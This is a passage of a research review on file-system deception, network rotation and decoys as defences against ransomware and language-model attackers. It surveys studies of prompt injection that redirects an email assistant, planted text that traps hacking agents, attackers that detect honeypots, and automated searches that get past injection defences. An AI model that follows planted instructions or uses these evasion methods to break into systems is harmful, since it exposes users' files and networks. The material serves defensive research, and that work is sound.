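Researchers have tested disguised files and folders mainly against ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. A file system that returns false information to ransomware can save most of the data. But the ransomware in these tests followed fixed rules that a language model need not follow. And if the model is the user's own agent following planted instructions, any false information that misleads it will also mislead the user.

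### Three kinds of false answer

*MTFS* (von der Assen, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) describes a Linux file system that sits on top of the ordinary one. When a program tries to list a folder or read a file, MTFS receives the request first. It can pass the request on, hold it back or alter the answer without changing the real files on the disk.

The simplest technique is delay. MTFS waits before answering each request, which can't stop an attack but gives other defences more time.

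Another technique adds a directory that contains itself. When a program lists a folder, MTFS returns some of the real contents plus a directory named "!". Opening "!" shows another "!", and so on without end. All the ransomware samples that von der Assen and colleagues had analysed searched depth-first, following each branch of the folder tree to its end before trying the next. An exclamation mark sorts ahead of letters and digits, so a program that takes names in order will enter "!" early and never finish. If it also needs a complete list of targets before it starts encrypting, it does no damage.

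The last technique hides file types. Many ransomware programs attack only certain types, such as documents. They recognise these by the suffix, like .pdf, or by the signature, a few fixed bytes at the start of the file. MTFS alters the suffix and randomises the signature in its responses, on the assumption that ransomware skips types it doesn't recognise.

An earlier system from the same group, described in *A Lightweight Moving Target Defense Framework for Multi-purpose Malware Affecting IoT Devices* (Von der Assen, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2022), replaced the suffix of each real file with a random string and kept a table for restoring it later. Malware that tried to steal 300 MB of PDF files from a device got 11 MB. But renaming real files takes a lot of work, and malware could still read the files' signatures. MTFS avoids both problems by changing only what it reports.

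Under Cho and colleagues' distinction, this is closer to deception than to moving target defence, because what is actually on the disk doesn't change. The directory's name, "!", isn't random, and the attacker doesn't have to guess anything. The directory works because of how the malware searches.

### Tests on real ransomware

Von der Assen and colleagues ran two ransomware samples on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with 979 files on it.

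| Technique | RansomwarePoC: files lost | Time | DarkRadiation: files lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 946 | 7 min 51 s | 976 | 1 min 14 s |
| Delay | 0 | 4 s | 976 | 15 min 7 s |
| Self-containing directory | 0 | 10 min 32 s | 0 | 31 min |
| Hidden file types | 0 | 4 s | 0 | 1 min 50 s |

The delay made DarkRadiation's attack about 12 times slower but did not save any files. It would help only if something else stopped the malware within 15 minutes.

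Two of the zeros for RansomwarePoC are weak evidence because the program crashed within four seconds, both with delay and with hidden file types. Delay conceals nothing, so the crashes may have been due to a compatibility problem rather than deception. That leaves one sample as clear evidence for hiding file types and two for the self-containing directory.

A larger test used 20,741 files, about 10.5 GB, spread over twenty folders. The team collected ransomware from 24 families, and 13 samples ran. Each sample had up to five minutes with MTFS and up to five without it. MTFS saved 97.01% of the bytes without relying on an attack detector. The published result doesn't show how much each of the three techniques contributed. It may also include data that the ransomware would not have encrypted anyway, since only six of the samples encrypted everything when there was no defence.

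RansomwarePoC did the most damage in this test, although it had earlier encrypted nothing on the protected Raspberry Pi. This time it started encrypting before it had finished listing its targets. So the protection can depend on the order of these two steps, which the malware's author can change.

There is little evidence that legitimate work still succeeds with MTFS. Von der Assen and colleagues timed three ordinary jobs with and without it and found almost no difference. Archiving files, for example, took 36.2 seconds with MTFS and 36.0 without. But an archiving program also works through the directories inside a folder, so the self-containing directory might have trapped it too, and the paper doesn't specify which techniques were switched on. *GuardFS* (von der Assen, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, states that nobody had assessed how MTFS affects ordinary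 programs.

### Deception triggered by detection

GuardFS gives false answers only to programs that behave like ransomware. It keeps a record of what each process, or running program, reads and writes, and a classifier judges the record every few seconds. One clue is how random the written data looks, measured by its Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i. The maximum score is 8, and encrypted data comes close to it. Compressed archives and photos score high too, so the classifier also uses how often the process reads and writes.

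A process that isn't flagged works with the real files. A flagged process can still read them, but when it tries to write, rename or delete anything, GuardFS does nothing and reports success. Killing the process, which is the usual response, shows the attacker that the malware has been detected. In the GuardFS tests, flagged ransomware kept running until it had worked through its targets, but did no further damage.

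The team tried each version of the defence once against each of eight ransomware samples, on about 10 GB of files.

| Response | Average data lost |
|---|---|
| No defence | 7.4 GB |
| Kill flagged processes | 190 MB |
| Report false success to flagged processes | 66 MB |
| The same, and hold back changes by new processes until the classifier has judged them | 17 MB |
| The same, but hold back changes by all processes for five seconds | 0.7 MB |

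The fall from 190 MB to 66 MB is weak evidence that false success works better than killing the process. With false success, less data was lost for three samples, more for three and the same amount for two. With either response, the malware runs freely until the classifier flags it, so much of the difference may come from how long detection took in each run.

Holding back changes made a much clearer difference. Under MTFS, delaying DarkRadiation saved nothing because no action followed the delay. GuardFS uses the delay to run a classifier that determines whether the changes should go ahead.

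Von der Assen and colleagues compare these losses with about 300 MB under MTFS, though the two tests used different sets of samples. They criticise MTFS for relying on malware to survey the whole file system before encrypting anything. GuardFS depends less on how malware searches, but it still depends on the malware encrypting files. It doesn't protect against theft, because a flagged process can keep reading. It also has to monitor every process constantly, and the delay is most noticeable in short jobs that start many processes, such as installing server software.

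Others have built on both ideas. In *CyberForce* (2023), Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues had a group of devices learn together, by trial and error, which moving target technique to use against each attack. *ORCAGen* (2026) proposes giving ransomware false reports of success or failure for particular file types while legitimate file operations continue normally.

### Rules a language model need not follow

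No published study seems to have tested an AI agent, or malware directed by a language model, in MTFS or GuardFS, so predictions of what such an attacker would do there have to be based on related experiments.

Skipping unknown file types is probably the easiest rule to drop, because a file's content usually reveals its type. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) point out that suffixes and signatures can be missing or faked, and describe a small Google model that recognises 113 types from three short samples, taken from the start, middle and end of a file. Its average F1 score, which counts both missed files and false matches, is 99%. A later version of the model recognises more than 200 types, according to *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026). *FiFTy* (2019) describes a tool that identifies 75 types from fragments, so it doesn't need the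 start of the file.

Nobody appears to have tested these tools on files disguised by MTFS, so they might misjudge some of them. But MTFS changes only the suffix and the first few bytes. It therefore fails what Hobson and colleagues call the coverage condition, because the unchanged bytes reveal what the changed ones were meant to hide. Plain text files have no signature to randomise, and a model will recognise a lease from its first paragraph.

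File names are also informative. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) found that two open models picked out 63% and 69% of the sensitive files on test machines from a list of the files alone. They did worse where they would have needed to read the contents. The lists included the usual suffixes, so the result doesn't show how much the suffixes helped. Still, a file called lease_signed is easy to recognise with any suffix. A defender could disguise the whole name, but the user's own agent would then have to work with the disguised name too, as it would with opaque tool names.

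It is less clear whether a model would escape from an endless directory. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) comes closest to testing this. It describes a fake file server that generates more folders as the visitor goes deeper, with tempting names such as db_backups. Three hacking agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacked machines protected by this trap. In 143 of 150 runs, the agent was still inside it when the run ended. Like the ransomware, the agents searched depth-first, and they never went back up to a parent folder.

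The agents stayed in the folders partly because each listing included hidden text telling them that the data they needed was further in. The server also accepted few commands, so the agents couldn't search the whole tree at once. The paper's claim that agents would continue indefinitely rests on about 25 rounds in the trap, because each run stopped after 30 rounds and the agents took four or five to get in. Newer models may not stay as long. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such planted text, and that attacking agents can recognise decoys.

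A little evidence suggests that models might stay even without the hidden text. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) observed that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 often followed one lead until it was exhausted before trying another. But the directory in MTFS should be easier to spot than the fake server, where each folder has a new name, because the model would see its location grow into a row of identical exclamation marks.

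Agents sometimes miss loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents that can repeat steps endlessly because their developers left out step limits or timeouts. *LoopTrap* (2026) compared eight agents and found consistent differences in what kept each one from stopping, so a directory that contains itself might trap only some models. A step limit in the program around the model will end the search even if the model never notices the loop.

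### Who receives the true view

A defence that misleads attackers still has to show the real files to legitimate programs. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues allow the defender to plant fake logs, but not to rename users' files or add anything that might confuse legitimate users. GuardFS gets around this limit by giving different answers to different processes, which it identifies by process ID. This works when the malware and the user's software are separate programs.

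Even then, the number isn't a perfect guide, because DarkRadiation splits its work among many processes and each one shows only part of the attack. A classifier that hadn't seen DarkRadiation in training was 95% to 97% accurate on it, compared with over 99% for each of the two other samples tested this way.

An AI agent acting on planted text is a harder problem. Suppose the user asks an email assistant what the rent is, and the assistant opens the lease to find out. It then reads an email whose planted text gets it to open the lease again and send it to a stranger. The file system receives two identical requests from the same process. If it returns the real lease both times, the attack succeeds, but if it returns a false one both times, the user gets the wrong rent.

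The file system would have to switch to the false view between the two requests, but nothing would trigger that switch in GuardFS. It checks for signs of encryption, and sending a document requires only reading it and writing a message. Even if GuardFS did flag the assistant, the assistant could still read the lease. The defender would need a different detector that could recognise when planted text had taken over the assistant. If such a detector were reliable, the program could pause the assistant and ask the user, without showing the assistant anything false.

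False alarms would also do more harm with an agent. In one GuardFS test, the classifier was 99.97% accurate on five-second stretches of activity. An eight-hour day contains 5,760 of these, so if the same error rate applied to harmless work, a process that was active all day would trigger about 1.7 false alarms, though GuardFS raised none during a backup. When a defence kills a process by mistake, the user can see that something has gone wrong, but when GuardFS wrongly flags an assistant, it falsely reports that the user's document has been saved, and the assistant tells the user the same.

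Treating everything an agent does as suspect wouldn't solve the problem either, because its actions can have effects after it stops. *AgentLoupe* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a harmful script and schedules it to run every hour. The computer's scheduler later starts the script as a process with no direct link to the agent, so a file system that had been giving the agent a false view could give the script access to the real files.

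A developer could instead choose which files the assistant can see for each task. For the question about the rent, the assistant might see only the folder that holds the lease. That would protect the user's other files from a planted instruction, but it is access control, and it works just as well with ordinary file names. The lease would remain exposed because the assistant needs to read it to answer.

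## Rotation and decoys against an attacking model

Premise 3 is that the attacker cannot learn the hidden detail in time to use it. This premise matters most when the attacker's own model is exploring a network. The defender can keep changing the network's names and routes (rotation) or plant decoys. On the published evidence, rotation every ten seconds delays a persistent attacker by a few minutes. Decoys have stopped most attacks by language models in tests, but they work less well against attackers that check for them.

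### How long a map lasts

Changing a network makes an attacker's map of it useless only if the change comes before the attacker has finished both learning the layout and acting on it. An attacker who needs eight seconds for both steps can't succeed if the network changes every seven seconds. If it changes every ten, the attack works only when it starts within two seconds after a change.

Farhad and colleagues used this condition to calculate attack success on MTD-Playground, their test network. The attacker starts outside, breaks into a public web server, moves to an internal application server and finally reaches a database. Every T seconds, a controller picks a new random route for traffic between the machines. Suppose the attacker takes L seconds to learn a route and A seconds to use it. For an attacker who starts at a random moment, the chance that the route stays valid long enough is

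R = (T − L − A)/T

or zero if L + A is longer than T. The main results assume that L is 3 seconds and A is 5. If routes change every 10 seconds, R is 2/10, or 20%. An attacker who needs a valid route for both internal moves then succeeds 0.2² = 4% of the time. If routes change every 30 seconds, R is 73% and the attacker succeeds 54% of the time.

The team considered three attacks. The first breaks into each machine in turn. The second gets the web server to forward requests to the application server, so it needs only one valid route. The third uses a stolen login, which shortens A by two seconds.

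| Attack | Success, changes every 10 s | Every 20 s | Every 30 s | Time to complete, no changes | Time to complete, changes every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into each machine | 4% | 36% | 54% | 63 s | 311 s |
| Forwarding through the web server | 20% | 60% | 73% | 43 s | 210 s |
| Stolen login | 16% | 49% | 64% | 63 s | 160 s |

Farhad and colleagues ran the attacks on the test network, but they calculated these success rates from the formula instead of counting successes, so the results depend heavily on the assumed times. If the attacker needs 2 seconds to learn and 3 to act, the success rates with 10-second changes rise to 25%, 50% and 49%. If each step takes 5 seconds, they fall to 0%, 0% and 4%. Most of the full network scans the team measured took 15 to 21 seconds, much longer than the 3 seconds assumed for learning a route. An attacker who needed a full scan each time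 would succeed less often than the table shows.

The success rates and completion times also describe different attackers. The 4% is the chance that an attacker makes both internal moves without a failure. The 311 seconds is the average time for an attacker who scans again after each failure and eventually gets through. When R is 20%, a scan gives a usable route one time in five, so scanning takes about five minutes instead of about one. For an attacker who can keep trying, the defence adds about four minutes, unless somebody notices the attack in the meantime.

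The attacker knew about the moving defences but didn't know the current routes. It could repeat a scan, but it followed a fixed sequence of steps and couldn't switch to another approach when one failed. Farhad and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt more.

An attacker's ability to switch approaches could matter a great deal, because rotation hinders some approaches less than others. The controller keeps ordinary traffic working when it changes routes, with no interruptions in ten test runs. This also helps an attacker who gets the web server to forward requests, because those requests travel over the server's own connection. The problem resembles deputy attacks on randomised programs, in which a program applies the secret for the attacker. Farhad and colleagues conclude that defenders need separate protection against forwarded requests.

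### When looking again is cheap

Unlike the simulated attacker, a language model can respond to a failed connection by reading the error, scanning again or trying another approach, and it can do this for hours without a person directing it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives an idea of how capable attacking models have become. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Earlier that year, the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, a 32-step exercise that would take a person about 20 hours, succeeded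 in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The Zero Energy result has important limits as evidence about rotation. The institute had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The test also covered finding a way in, not coping with a network that keeps changing. But the result suggests that repeated scanning is cheap. The model cost $50 for 318 minutes, or about 16 cents a minute, so the four-minute delay in MTD-Playground would add about 65 cents to the attacker's bill. This comparison is rough because the two networks are very different and a model doesn't necessarily cost the same for every minute it runs.

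A model's pauses to think between steps should help fast rotation only if the model has to think during the urgent steps. If it took 30 seconds to decide what to do with a scan, a route that changed every 10 seconds would be out of date. But the model can choose its approach once and leave the urgent steps to ordinary software. Evans and colleagues made much the same point about randomised programs.

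The gap can be even shorter for an agent's interface, because an intruding model can list a folder and open a file within moments. A random file name would have to change between those two steps to expire in time, and the company's own software would have to keep up with every change.

Much of what an intruder learns doesn't expire. Changing a web server's address doesn't remove a flaw in its software, and the intruder still knows that the finance department keeps the contracts. A stolen password works until somebody replaces it. Unless rotation changes these things too, the intruder only needs to find the same target again.

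Little research tests rotation directly against attacking models. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) identifies a gap in knowledge about how autonomous attackers perform when defences change and respond. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted the defences in 92 papers and found that moving target defence was the least explored category, at 5.4% (about five papers). It also warns that such defences can make agents much less reliable. One paper it cites in this category, *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, relies mainly on false information rather than on changing anything.

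### False information that stays in place

A rotated route soon goes out of date, but an attacker who is quick enough can look again and use the new route before it changes. Looking again does not help against a decoy, which can stay in place indefinitely and shows the same false information each time, so the attacker has to become suspicious of it.

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted misleading text in places an intruder would come across, such as logs, settings and hidden comments in web pages. Some text suggested a machine had no weaknesses. Other text pointed to weaknesses or login details that didn't exist, to waste the intruder's time. Some was bait that would reveal the intruder to the defender.

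They first tested how single pieces of planted text affected three attacking agents, each running on four models from 2024. On average, the text had its intended effect 55% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Usually the agent recorded the false information in its notes. Adding an explicit instruction to the text, as in a prompt injection, generally made it less effective, because models often recognised the manipulation attempt and were less suspicious of a plain false statement.

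The main test used 11 practice machines with deliberate weaknesses. The attacker was PentestGPT, which used GPT-4o to plan the intrusion and keep a running list of tasks. The team ran it three times on each machine with no defence and three times with ten pieces of misleading text in place as a defence. PentestGPT never got into a defended machine.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report this as a 100% success rate for the defence across 11 machines, but the agent also failed to get into four of them when they were undefended. The defence could therefore have made a difference on only seven machines, or in 21 defended runs. It's still a strong result against that agent, but the agent used GPT-4o, which is far less capable than the model that broke into Zero Energy.

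The planted text seems to have worked partly by filling the agent's task list with false leads. In a separate test, the team gave PentestGPT an obviously valuable task and then added irrelevant ones. By the time the list reached about 60 tasks, the agent picked the valuable one only about 20% of the time, down from 100%, although all the tasks still fitted in the model's context. Better models may be harder to distract, but the defender can easily add more false leads.

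### Attackers that expect decoys

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then made the attackers aware of the defence in several ways. They used 2,000 pieces of data, half harmless and half containing planted text, and tested the attackers on reworded versions of the same examples, which should have favoured the attackers. The table shows how often the planted text still worked and how often the attackers rejected harmless data as a trap.

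| Attacker, using GPT-4o | Planted text still worked | Harmless data wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the defence | 84% | Not measured |
| Given relevant passages from the paper | 78% | 9% |
| Given similar examples of planted text | 74% | 8% |
| Instructed to avoid the known techniques | 1% | 94% |
| Fine-tuned on the examples | 11% | 49% |
| Majority vote of several detectors | 14% | 25% |

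Giving the attacking model information about the defence barely helped it. Instructing it to avoid the techniques stopped almost all of the planted text from working, but the model then rejected nearly everything else too. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) gave a better balance, but the model still rejected about half of the harmless data, so it will miss many of the real ways in.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that even the majority vote doesn't protect the attacker well enough. If each piece of planted text works 14.19% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − (1 − 0.1419)¹⁰, or about 78%. This assumes the attacker's mistakes are independent, but an attacker that recognises one false log entry will probably recognise a similar one on the next machine, so the true figure could be lower. Planted text that works once also doesn't necessarily end an attack,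 particularly if the attacker can go back and check it.

Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, studied an attacker that does check. Their test network had 12 real, vulnerable machines and 8 honeypots, which are decoy machines that record what intruders do. The attacker had a limited budget for running its model, so time spent on a honeypot left less for real targets.

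Before the agent tried to enter a machine, a detection program checked whether the machine's replies resembled those of a known honeypot. The agent skipped the most suspicious machines and ranked the rest by how genuine they seemed, how serious their weaknesses were and how much of its budget it had already used on them. If the agent got in, a second program tested whether the machine behaved like a real one, and the agent left if it didn't. Xie and colleagues found that this policy let the agent use its budget effectively to break into real machines.

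The two attackers faced different problems, which helps explain why this result looks like the opposite of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues'. PentestGPT had one machine to break into, so rejecting a harmless piece of data could mean missing the only way in. The agent in the honeypot study had 12 real targets, so it could skip one by mistake and still have others to attack. It could also test how a machine behaved, whereas the informed versions of GPT-4o had only text to judge. Testing helps because a machine that imitates only part of an operating system will eventually respond incorrectly, while a false log entry may read exactly like a true one.

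The honeypot study also made honeypots easier to detect than they might be in a real company. Its honeypots mainly imitated a few common services, and the defenders didn't change them during the attack. The network blocked some outgoing connections from honeypots that it allowed from real machines, and the second detection program relied partly on this difference. A company could remove that clue by restricting outgoing traffic from its real servers too, which would also make stolen data harder to send out.

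### Decoys that respond to the attacker

Several recent defences change the decoy as the attack proceeds to keep it convincing. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentSnare* that advanced agents gradually learn to recognise decoys set up in advance, and then return to the real target. Their system uses a language model to build new parts of a false computer as the attacker explores it. A large model would be too slow and expensive for most websites, so they trained a small one.

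*AgentTrap* (2026) also adapts a honeypot's responses to the attacker's actions. It tested eight attacking agents on a website with one real weakness and a separate decoy, and compared the responsive decoy with fixed ones.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSnare, a defence that sets out lures and moves the attackers it flags to an isolated copy of the service. A language model writes the defence's plans and rules beforehand, and they stay fixed while the system runs. The paper reports that attackers made three attempts at each of 15 tasks based on known software flaws, and no attempt broke into the real target.

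Moving attackers to a copy of the service, like GuardFS's false answers to ransomware, works only if the defence recognises the attacker. If it flags a customer by mistake, that customer could end up using the copy and lose any changes made there. An attacker that ignores the lures stays on the real service.

Attackers can also adapt. *Rouxii* (2026) describes attacking agents that have explicit knowledge of deception, arguing that earlier tests unfairly favoured the defender by leaving that knowledge out. Decoys that work against agents that don't expect them may therefore stop working, even if the models stay the same.

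Ayzenshteyn and colleagues suggest that a defender could watch an intruder's progress and add new traps along the way, which they describe as a form of moving target defence. This would also fit Cho and colleagues' definition. But the protection would still come mostly from the false information, and the changes would serve mainly to keep the attacker from recognising it.

### Using AI to rotate faster

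If AI gives attackers cheap reconnaissance, it might also make rotation cheaper for defenders. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, make this argument as one of 16 case studies of security ideas that AI agents could revive. They name four obstacles that have kept moving target defence from wide use:

- The system has to change faster than attackers can adapt, often within seconds, and people can't reconfigure it that quickly.
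- Few people have the necessary knowledge of compilers, networks and running software.
- A design for one system rarely works for another.
- Nobody has a practical general method for deciding what to change, how often and at what cost.

One paper proposes that AI agents could study a system, produce different versions of it and schedule the changes, but the paper has no measurements of rotation to support this.

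The case for using AI agents seems stronger for preparing the changes than for making them quickly. The controller in MTD-Playground already changes routes every ten seconds without AI, but it can't rewrite the web server so that an attack on one version fails on the next. If agents could produce such versions easily, rotation could invalidate some of what an attacker still knows after a change of address, including some knowledge of software flaws. It would help less if every version contained the same logic error, such as forwarding requests that it should refuse. The defender would also have to test that each version still worked. Ciocarlie and colleagues add that agents doing security work must themselves be secure, since they could introduce new weaknesses.

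*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rotate the running copies of AI services on a schedule or after an alert. It uses Kubernetes, a common system for running software in isolated units called containers, to destroy each copy and start a clean one from the original files. The new copy has a different network address, and anything an intruder left in the old one's memory is gone. If the developer also replaces passwords and access keys on the same schedule, stolen ones stop working.

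Removing an intruder's access could achieve more than changing the route to a machine. An attack as long as the fastest one on Zero Energy would span five hourly replacements, and the attacker might have to break in again after each. But hourly replacement would hardly affect a quick attack. By Farhad and colleagues' formula, an attacker who needs eight seconds has a 99.8% chance of finishing before the next change ((3,600 − 8)/3,600).

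Sheriff and colleagues acknowledge that a very fast attack may succeed before ADA removes the intruder. An attacker can also infect the new copy soon after it starts, because ADA builds it from the same files and it may have the same flaw. Frequent replacement can hide repeated break-ins by destroying the evidence. Sheriff and colleagues propose measuring how long ADA takes to remove intruders, how much extra work it creates for them and how much it disrupts the service, but report no results.

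They also list prompt injection among the attacks that rotation can counter, by changing the agent's environment for each session. That is doubtful when the planted text is in an email, because the email stays in the mailbox when ADA replaces the agent, and the new copy can read it too. Services that need to remember earlier work are harder still, and Sheriff and colleagues call these ADA's main challenge. An assistant restarted halfway through a long task has to get its notes back, and if planted text has already influenced them, restoring them also restores the attacker's influence.

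## Attackers that know the defence or learn by probing

Researchers call two kinds of attacker "adaptive", those that know the defence and those that learn by probing, and a random value protects differently against each. In published tests, attackers who kept revising their planted text got past most defences that rely on a model's judgement, sometimes in fewer than ten tries. As far as the papers describe them, none of those defences drew a new random value for each request, so the success rates don't carry over to randomised interfaces. But the tests do show how readily attackers can find wording that works without using any hidden detail.

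### Two meanings of "adaptive"

*PIPETTE* points out that machine-learning and security papers use the word "adaptive" differently. Machine-learning papers usually mean a defence-aware attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Security papers usually mean an iterative attacker, who attacks, looks at the result and revises the attack. An attacker can be both, or can keep revising an attack without knowing which defence is in use.

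Suppose the email assistant puts each email between markers that contain a new nonce of eight hexadecimal characters. An attacker who knows the defence knows the marker's length, character set and position, but must still guess the nonce from 4.3 billion possible values. This knowledge can still help if the model doesn't check markers strictly, as when GPT-3.5 accepted made-up boundary strings in the FATH experiments.

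Repetition barely improves the odds of guessing the nonce, since a thousand tries with one guess each give a chance of about 1 in 4.3 million. But each try also tests the attack's wording, and an iterative attacker can keep wording that worked. This raises P̄ in PPA's breach formula, which is the average chance that an attack works without a correct guess. Extra separators can't reduce P̄. If a search found wording that raised it from 5% to 50%, the chance of a breach with 84 separators would go from 6.1% to 50.6%.

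Such wording is likely to exist because an attack's strategy is separate from its words. *PIPETTE* notes that two planted texts can have almost no words in common and still use the same strategy, such as pretending that the assistant has already finished the user's task. A new marker or field name doesn't make that pretence less believable.

### Optimising over the randomness

Similar defences have been tried for image classifiers. An attacker can make tiny changes to a picture so that a classifier mislabels it, usually by calculating the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Some defences added randomness to disrupt this calculation. One randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it, so changes that worked on one version might not work on the next.

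Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got round such defences by attacking the average. If t is a random transformation, x the picture and f the score the attacker wants to raise, the attacker follows

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/m) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

In practice, the attacker draws m transformations, computes the gradient for each and takes the mean. The finished picture fools the classifier under most transformations, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the defender will use. Against the resizing defence, the classifier's accuracy on attacked pictures fell to zero.

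The idea carries over to planted text, with trial and error in place of gradients. Let s(x, r) be 1 if text x succeeds when the random value is r, and 0 if it fails. The attacker wants a text with a high average over all n values:

J(x) = (1/n) Σ s(x, r)

When an assistant redraws its nonce for each try, repeated tries estimate a text's average success rate across nonces. Redrawing therefore steers the attacker towards texts that work with any nonce, because a text that needs one particular nonce fails nearly every time and the attacker drops it.

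Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search in *AutoDojo*, but the detail hidden from the attacker was the user's request. The attacker wrote one text without knowing which of many requests the agent would be working on, and scored it by the number of requests under which it succeeded. Against GPT-4o mini with no defence, the resulting texts worked in 52.4% of cases. So an attacker who doesn't know a detail of the situation can still find text that often works.

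Averaging over repeated runs works less well for text than for images. If an attack text succeeds half the time, an estimate of its success rate from 20 runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the attacker usually has no gradient showing which words to change. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes automated attacks on language models as slower and less reliable than those on image classifiers.

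The analogy fails when an attack has to reproduce the nonce exactly. Resizing a picture slightly leaves most of the attacker's changes in place, so one picture can work for many draws, but a guessed nonce fails completely if even one character is wrong. Any text that contains a single guess therefore has J(x) = 1/n regardless of its other wording, which leaves the search with no signal to guide it.

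An attacker who has to supply a random element reference on a web page needs the exact value, because the program looks it up. The wording of the attack matters if the attacker can instead persuade the model to pick the right button by its label. With random field names, how exact the match has to be depends on the model, so only an experiment can show how well averaging works against them.

### What repeated attempts achieved

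*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Its automated attacks all worked by repeatedly generating texts, scoring the results and revising the best texts. In one version, a language model learned from rewards over 32 sessions of five tries each, or 160 tries per test case. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

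On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and against a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The search raised success above 95% for both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, it raised success from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a small model that detects injections, did best of the four filters tested, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, regardless of how much computation it took.

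Ma and colleagues used a much weaker attacker. It knew the broad families of defence but not which one it faced, and it saw only how many times each attack text had succeeded. A language model reviewed a set of existing attacks and their scores, proposed reasons why some had done better and wrote a new text, then repeated this until it had written six. The team tested ten defences on five models. The table shows attack success for six defences on two models, and the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o mini completed when there was no attack.

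| Defence | GPT-4o mini: fixed | GPT-4o mini: revised | GPT-5.4 mini: fixed | GPT-5.4 mini: revised | Ordinary tasks, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 6.9% | 8.7% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% | 0% | 5.1% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 49.1% |
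| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 26.3% |

The filters, PIGuard and DataFilter, lost the most protection. Attack success fell in some rows because the search had to return a new text even when the fixed attack worked better. The choice of model mattered as much as the defence. GPT-5.4 mini with no defence let through far fewer attacks than GPT-4o mini with PIGuard.

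Ma and colleagues tried each text with every user request that led the agent to read it. The Slack tasks include 21 requests, so testing six texts could take up to 126 runs. Most of the gain came early, though. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate was 26.0% after two new texts, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve.

*PIPETTE* trains the agent's model to resist attacks. An attacker model learns to write planted texts and earns an extra reward when a text succeeds with a strategy that isn't yet in a growing catalogue. The agent's model then trains on those texts and learns to check whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

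The paper tested the result with two automated searches on 40 cases. Tree search branches out from promising texts and drops weak ones, with up to 250 tries per case. Genetic search keeps a varied set of texts and revises them, with up to 248 tries per case. Both searches improved their texts by trial and error, without any information about *PIPETTE*.

| Model | Defence | Fixed attacks, average | Tree search | Genetic search |
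|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *PIPETTE* | 0.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | None | 17.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | *PIPETTE* | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 47.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | *PIPETTE* | 2.2% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

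Each fixed attack covered 420 cases, whereas a single case in the searches is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the fixed attacks showed no clear difference between *PIPETTE* and SecOPD, an earlier trained defence, while genetic search succeeded six times as often against SecOPD as against *PIPETTE*. The searches used a small model to write the attacks, and a larger budget might achieve more, according to the paper.

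*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recorded how many tries the successful attacks needed. The attacker had a description of the defence, saw which tool calls were blocked and could make up to 200 tries at each of 61 cases. The AttriGuard defence reruns the agent on a version of the outside text with the commanding language toned down, then blocks any tool call the agent no longer makes. The paper compared it with several other defences, including PromptArmor, which uses a language model to delete planted instructions, and MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls.

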